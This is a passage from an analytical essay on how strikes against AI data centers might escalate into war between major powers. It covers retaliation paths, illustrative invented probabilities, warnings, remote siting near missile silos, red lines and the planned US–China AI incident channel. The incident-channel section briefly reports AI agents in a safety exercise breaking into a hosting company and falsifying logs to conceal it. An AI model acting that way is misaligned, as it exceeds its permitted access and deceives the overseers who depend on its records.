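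The main evidence against this path is Russia's mild reaction when Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit Russian early-warning radars in 2024. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep vital work off commercial sites, or at least to have a backup elsewhere.

Acton thinks the best remedies for now are those a government can adopt alone. It could make one senior official responsible for checking whether war plans might accidentally threaten a rival's nuclear command, and it could design its own systems to be less tempting to attack. He also thinks warning rivals not to attack could help, but he objects to how the Pentagon did so in 2018, when it threatened possible nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on US nuclear command. He considers that threat disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster.

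A state could go further and tell its rivals which campuses to avoid, but a government that wanted to protect its AI industry could then put a small warning office in every large campus.

### Allies, patrons and the owner's government

A strike on an American company's campus in Abu Dhabi could draw in the United States if Americans died or the Emirati government asked for help. American forces have also operated Patriot air-defence batteries in the Emirates, so American soldiers might shoot at an attacker's missiles. The attacker would then have to kill them to stop the battery from firing.

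During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly avoided fighting each other over the states and groups they backed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes this to communication channels built up over decades of crises, having hours to decide, each side's recognition of the other's nuclear red lines, and the superpowers' loose control over their clients. Loose control helped because Moscow could say it had not ordered a client's attack, and Washington could choose to believe it.

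That last protection would be much weaker for a data center. A patron can treat the destruction of a client's tank as the client's loss, but a data center's computers may belong to the patron's own companies, such as Microsoft or OpenAI, and the people running them may be its citizens. One building could also hold servers rented by customers from several countries, so a single missile might give two major powers a grievance.

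The states that helped the attacker could be drawn in as well. If bombers took off from a base in a third country, the struck state could hit that base, as Iran hit Al Udeid in Qatar in 2025.

Iran's behaviour in 2026 supports both the fear and the doubts. It damaged Amazon's sites and threatened to destroy OpenAI's Stargate campus in the Emirates, which *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) values at $30 billion. It did not carry out that threat. The United States was already at war with Iran, so this is weak evidence about a strike in peacetime. France did not go to war over the death of its citizen at Osirak in 1981. If the owner's government treated the loss as commercial, or the host asked it to stay out, the strike would not lead to war by this path.

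### A reply somewhere else

China could respond to a strike by blockading Taiwan, seizing one of the small islands that Taiwan holds, or firing at American bases in Japan and Guam, which far more of its missiles can reach than can reach the US mainland. A blockade might appeal to Chinese leaders because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so they could present the blockade as an answer to an attack on Chinese AI.

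Chinese leaders might regard a blockade of Taiwan as restraint, since no missile would land on American soil. Officials in Washington, Tokyo and Taipei would see it as the start of the war over Taiwan that they had feared for years. American commanders would have to decide whether to escort cargo ships through the blockade. If they did, Chinese captains would have to decide whether to fire.

In 1962, Kennedy expected the Soviets to answer an air strike on Cuba by taking West Berlin. In 2026, Iran responded to an air campaign by closing the Strait of Hormuz. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would increase existing tensions and make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, even before anyone bombs a data center.

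China might not want to begin its most important war on a date the United States had chosen. A blockade could take weeks to organise properly, and a failed one would leave Beijing worse off than doing nothing. Beijing has milder options, such as cutting off exports of rare earths, the metals that American weapons and electronics factories need. Some strategists would also prefer a fight between warships to missiles landing near cities, because fewer civilians would die and either side could withdraw. This path to war is most dangerous if Chinese leaders already think a war over Taiwan is coming.

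### A strike that has to be repeated

After a raid, satellite pictures would show burned roofs and wrecked transformers, but not how many chips still worked or whether the owner had moved them, as Yandex says it did. The attacking government would then have to choose between stopping, even though the danger might remain, and striking again when the defenders were ready.

Even if each strike were very reliable, an attack on many sites would probably fail at one or more of them. An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of twelve sites would destroy all twelve only 28% of the time. The attacker would also struggle to know which projects mattered. American and British aircraft confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust in paper filters, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, probably nothing similar will reveal the arrival of superintelligence.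 Without such evidence, a government would also find it hard to tell when the danger had passed.

A second strike would undermine any claim that the first had been a limited act. The defender's air force would be on alert, so the attacker would have more reason to bomb radars and airfields. If an aircraft crashed or its crew were captured, the conflict would also involve a rescue mission or a hostage dispute. The closest example is the 2026 war with Iran, in which the attackers apparently hit some of the same nuclear sites again.

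The attacker could avoid this path to war by accepting partial success and announcing that it had finished. Trump did so after bombing Iran in June 2025, and the peace lasted eight months. If the target were a small country, the major powers could refuse to sell it replacement chips instead of bombing it again.

### Which paths apply to which strike

| Path | Small state with no protector | Third country hosting a major power's companies | Major power's own territory |
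|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation that spreads | Possible, with weaker weapons | Yes, if the host or the owner's government replies | Yes |
| Air defences hit first | Usually avoidable | Yes, and the crews may be the patron's | Yes |
| Nuclear entanglement | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but the patron's forces may use the site | Yes |
| Other states drawn in | Only if foreigners die or own the chips | The main danger | Yes, through alliances |
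| Reply elsewhere | Attacks on shipping or embassies | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated strikes | Yes, unless suppliers cut the state off | Yes, the owner has other campuses | Yes, probably many |

In the first case, a strike could start a regional war, but it would need some unexpected link to bring in a second major power, such as a Chinese engineer among the dead or chips that an American company secretly owned. In the second case, most of the risk depends on how the owner's government reacts in the first days. In the third, all six paths are possible, and one can lead to another. A partial failure leads to another raid, which has to go through alerted defences, and those defences may share radars with the nuclear forces.

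### What the chances might add up to

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how uncertain steps combine. Suppose that one major power openly bombs a campus on another's soil. Count it as a general war if the two countries' main forces fight for weeks, whether or not anyone uses nuclear weapons. Give the steps these chances:

- 0.9 that the struck state confidently identifies the attacker
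- 0.8 that it then replies with military force
- 0.5 that the attacker strikes again after the reply
- 0.4 that the second round grows into a general war

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 0.144 chance of war, or about one in seven. If an attacker carried out three such strikes and each had that risk independently, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.856³, or about 0.37.

Halving any one of the four numbers halves the result, but some are more uncertain than others. The next table varies one number at a time across a range that a reasonable person might defend. These ranges are invented too.

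| Step | Value used | Range | Chance of war from one strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the attacker | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Military reply | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Second round | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| General war | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.02 to 0.22 |

The last step, from repeated strikes to general war, matters most because it has the least historical evidence. Governments can usually trace a missile salvo, and nuclear-armed states have nearly always retaliated for attacks that the attacker admitted. India and Pakistan stopped after one round in 2019 but continued in 2025, which fits a roughly 50% chance of a second round, though two cases prove little. Only the 2025 fighting reached a second round. It ended without a general war, but we can't tell from one case whether the chance of general war at that point is 5% or 60%.

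The value for a military reply may even be too low. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an AI model that put the chance of Iranian retaliation at about 90%. The model relied on news reports from February 2026, in which Iranian officials promised a "severe" response even to "limited" American action. Iran carried out that threat within hours, although the attack that prompted it was far from limited.

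The first two numbers also tend to rise and fall together. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could help to create weapons that are hard to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks, and disinformation that hides the culprit. For covert sabotage, the chance of identifying the attacker might be 0.5. If the government was less sure who was responsible and had no burning buildings to show its public, the chance that it would use force might be only 0.4. With the other two steps unchanged, the chance of war falls to 0.04. This assumes that the sabotage killed nobody and that the victim did not blame the wrong country.

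The strikes are probably not independent, because each one could raise or lower the risk of war from the next. Suppose that half of all rivals are patient, with a 0.02 chance of war per strike, and half are volatile, with a 0.268 chance. The average is still 0.144. But an attacker whose first strike didn't start a war is probably facing a patient rival, so the chance of war over three strikes is 0.33, compared with 0.37 if the strikes were independent.

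Each strike can also make the target more likely to go to war. If the chance rises from 0.144 on the first strike to 0.25 on the second and 0.4 on the third, the total chance of war over the three is 0.61. A rising chance seems more realistic for a campaign meant to hold a country back for years, since its leaders could no longer believe each raid was the last. Ten independent strikes, each with a 0.144 chance, would give a total of 0.79, but assuming independence makes little sense by then, because a country that has suffered ten air raids is already at war.

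The calculation also assumes that a crisis escalates one step at a time. Generous and colleagues expect that AI could let a minor crisis skip steps and quickly become a major war. An attack on an entangled site could also lead straight to a major war, without a second round. But leaders who saw a war coming might work much harder to stop it than the 0.4 implies.

### Warning the other side first

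A warning could save most of the people on a campus. The daytime strike in the earlier example killed about 105 people, but if a warning had let nine in ten leave, about ten would have died. Iran gave notice before firing at American bases in 2020 and 2025. Nobody died at either base, and Trump did not retaliate.

Warnings range from an ultimatum weeks ahead to a phone call as the missiles launch. An ultimatum gives the owner time to save the chips. Nvidia's large AI racks hold 72 processors each, so the 440,000 processors at Colossus 2 would fill about 6,100 racks. A company could not move them in two hours, but it could move many of them in a month. A late call would save people but not the chips, if someone relayed it to the site in time.

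Even two hours' warning would let the defenders launch fighters and switch on every radar. The attacker's generals would then want either to strike without notice or to send a larger raid, and a larger raid looks more like general war.

The struck state would also have to believe the message, a problem American planners could not solve in 1962. A government planning a general attack would have good reason to claim that its missiles were conventional and its aims limited. Iran's warnings worked partly because Iran was the weaker side and was responding to an attack.

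### Building far from cities

Building large data centers far from cities, as the MAIM proposal suggests, would protect nearby residents from a strike, and a leader might face less pressure to retaliate. But a strike could still kill builders at a remote campus, and leaders would be more tempted to order a strike if they expected it to kill few people.

Remote sites have another drawback, because missile silos are in remote areas too. In 2021 researchers found fields of new Chinese silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. A year later China chose Gansu and Inner Mongolia as two of the sites for its national computing hubs. In the United States, two companies announced a 1.8-gigawatt AI campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2025, and the Air Force base at Cheyenne runs a field of nuclear missiles. Chinese officers tracking cruise missiles headed for a campus in Gansu could not easily rule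 out that the silos were the target. Moving data centers away from cities may therefore protect civilians from a stray missile but make a strike more likely to look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent.

### Agreeing on red lines

Governments could agree on how far an AI project may go before a rival would treat it as a threat. Generous and colleagues say nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, or how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. They want governments to develop norms on when such sites are lawful targets, though they call these measures imperfect.

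A limit on AI ability would be hard to check because outsiders cannot easily measure ability. An attacker would struggle to know when to stop bombing for the same reason. Governments can more easily estimate a campus's electricity use or count its chips, but better algorithms keep raising what a given number of chips can do. A limit on chips or electricity that seemed safe one year could be far too high two years later. Publishing a limit would also have the drawbacks of any precise threat, as Obama found over Syria.

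Agreeing on what not to attack might be easier. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site during their 2025 fighting. The United States and China could make a similar list of data centers, or at least promise not to attack power stations and hospitals' servers.

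Such a pact would weaken MAIM, which relies on each side's fear of losing its data centers. A government that expected superintelligence to be fatal, or that feared a rival's monopoly, would not promise to leave the most dangerous sites alone. A list of protected sites would also identify targets for any government that later broke the agreement.

### Joint action by Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China agreed to stop a third country's project together, that country would have no major power to turn to for help, except perhaps Russia. That would rule out most of the ways a strike could lead to a war between major powers. Joint pressure might also make bombing unnecessary, since the two governments could cut off the supply of chips.

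In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are fairly hopeful about cooperation. They argue that a country's own choices affect whether its rival races, and that both would be safer if they cooperated. People who want their country to race usually assume that the rival will race whatever happens, which would make restraint foolish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list preventive war among the dangers of racing.

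Joint action can fail, as it did with North Korea. China and the United States both voted for UN sanctions on its nuclear program from 2006 to 2017, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. An AI project might be easier to cut off from parts than a bomb program, because so few companies make advanced chips. But China and the United States might disagree about whether a project was dangerous, particularly if one of them had supplied it. Joint enforcement would also not cover the projects most likely to produce superintelligence, which are in those two countries.

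### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House said the US and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

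The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced since that the line is working. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes its proposed scope as serious incidents involving each country's own models. That would cover an AI system going out of control but apparently not an imminent government strike on a data center.

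*US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA, quotes specialists who expect practical obstacles. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

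The channel could still prevent a war over an attack that nobody ordered. Reuters reported that during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. If agents like those got into a Chinese data center and shut down its cooling, Chinese investigators would find American software and signs of a cover-up. A prompt call from Washington, with technical evidence, might persuade them that nobody had ordered the attack, but the United States would have to admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about its systems. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

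Beijing would have reason to doubt such a call. Under the MAIM proposal, states would disguise some sabotage as ordinary faults, and a government that had sabotaged a training run could use the line to blame a runaway AI. A few honest reports of small incidents would make a later report of a large one easier to believe, which is a reason to start using the line early.

After a missile strike, the military channels would matter more. American and Chinese officers held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China has suspended or refused such contact when relations were worst. It suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024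 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.
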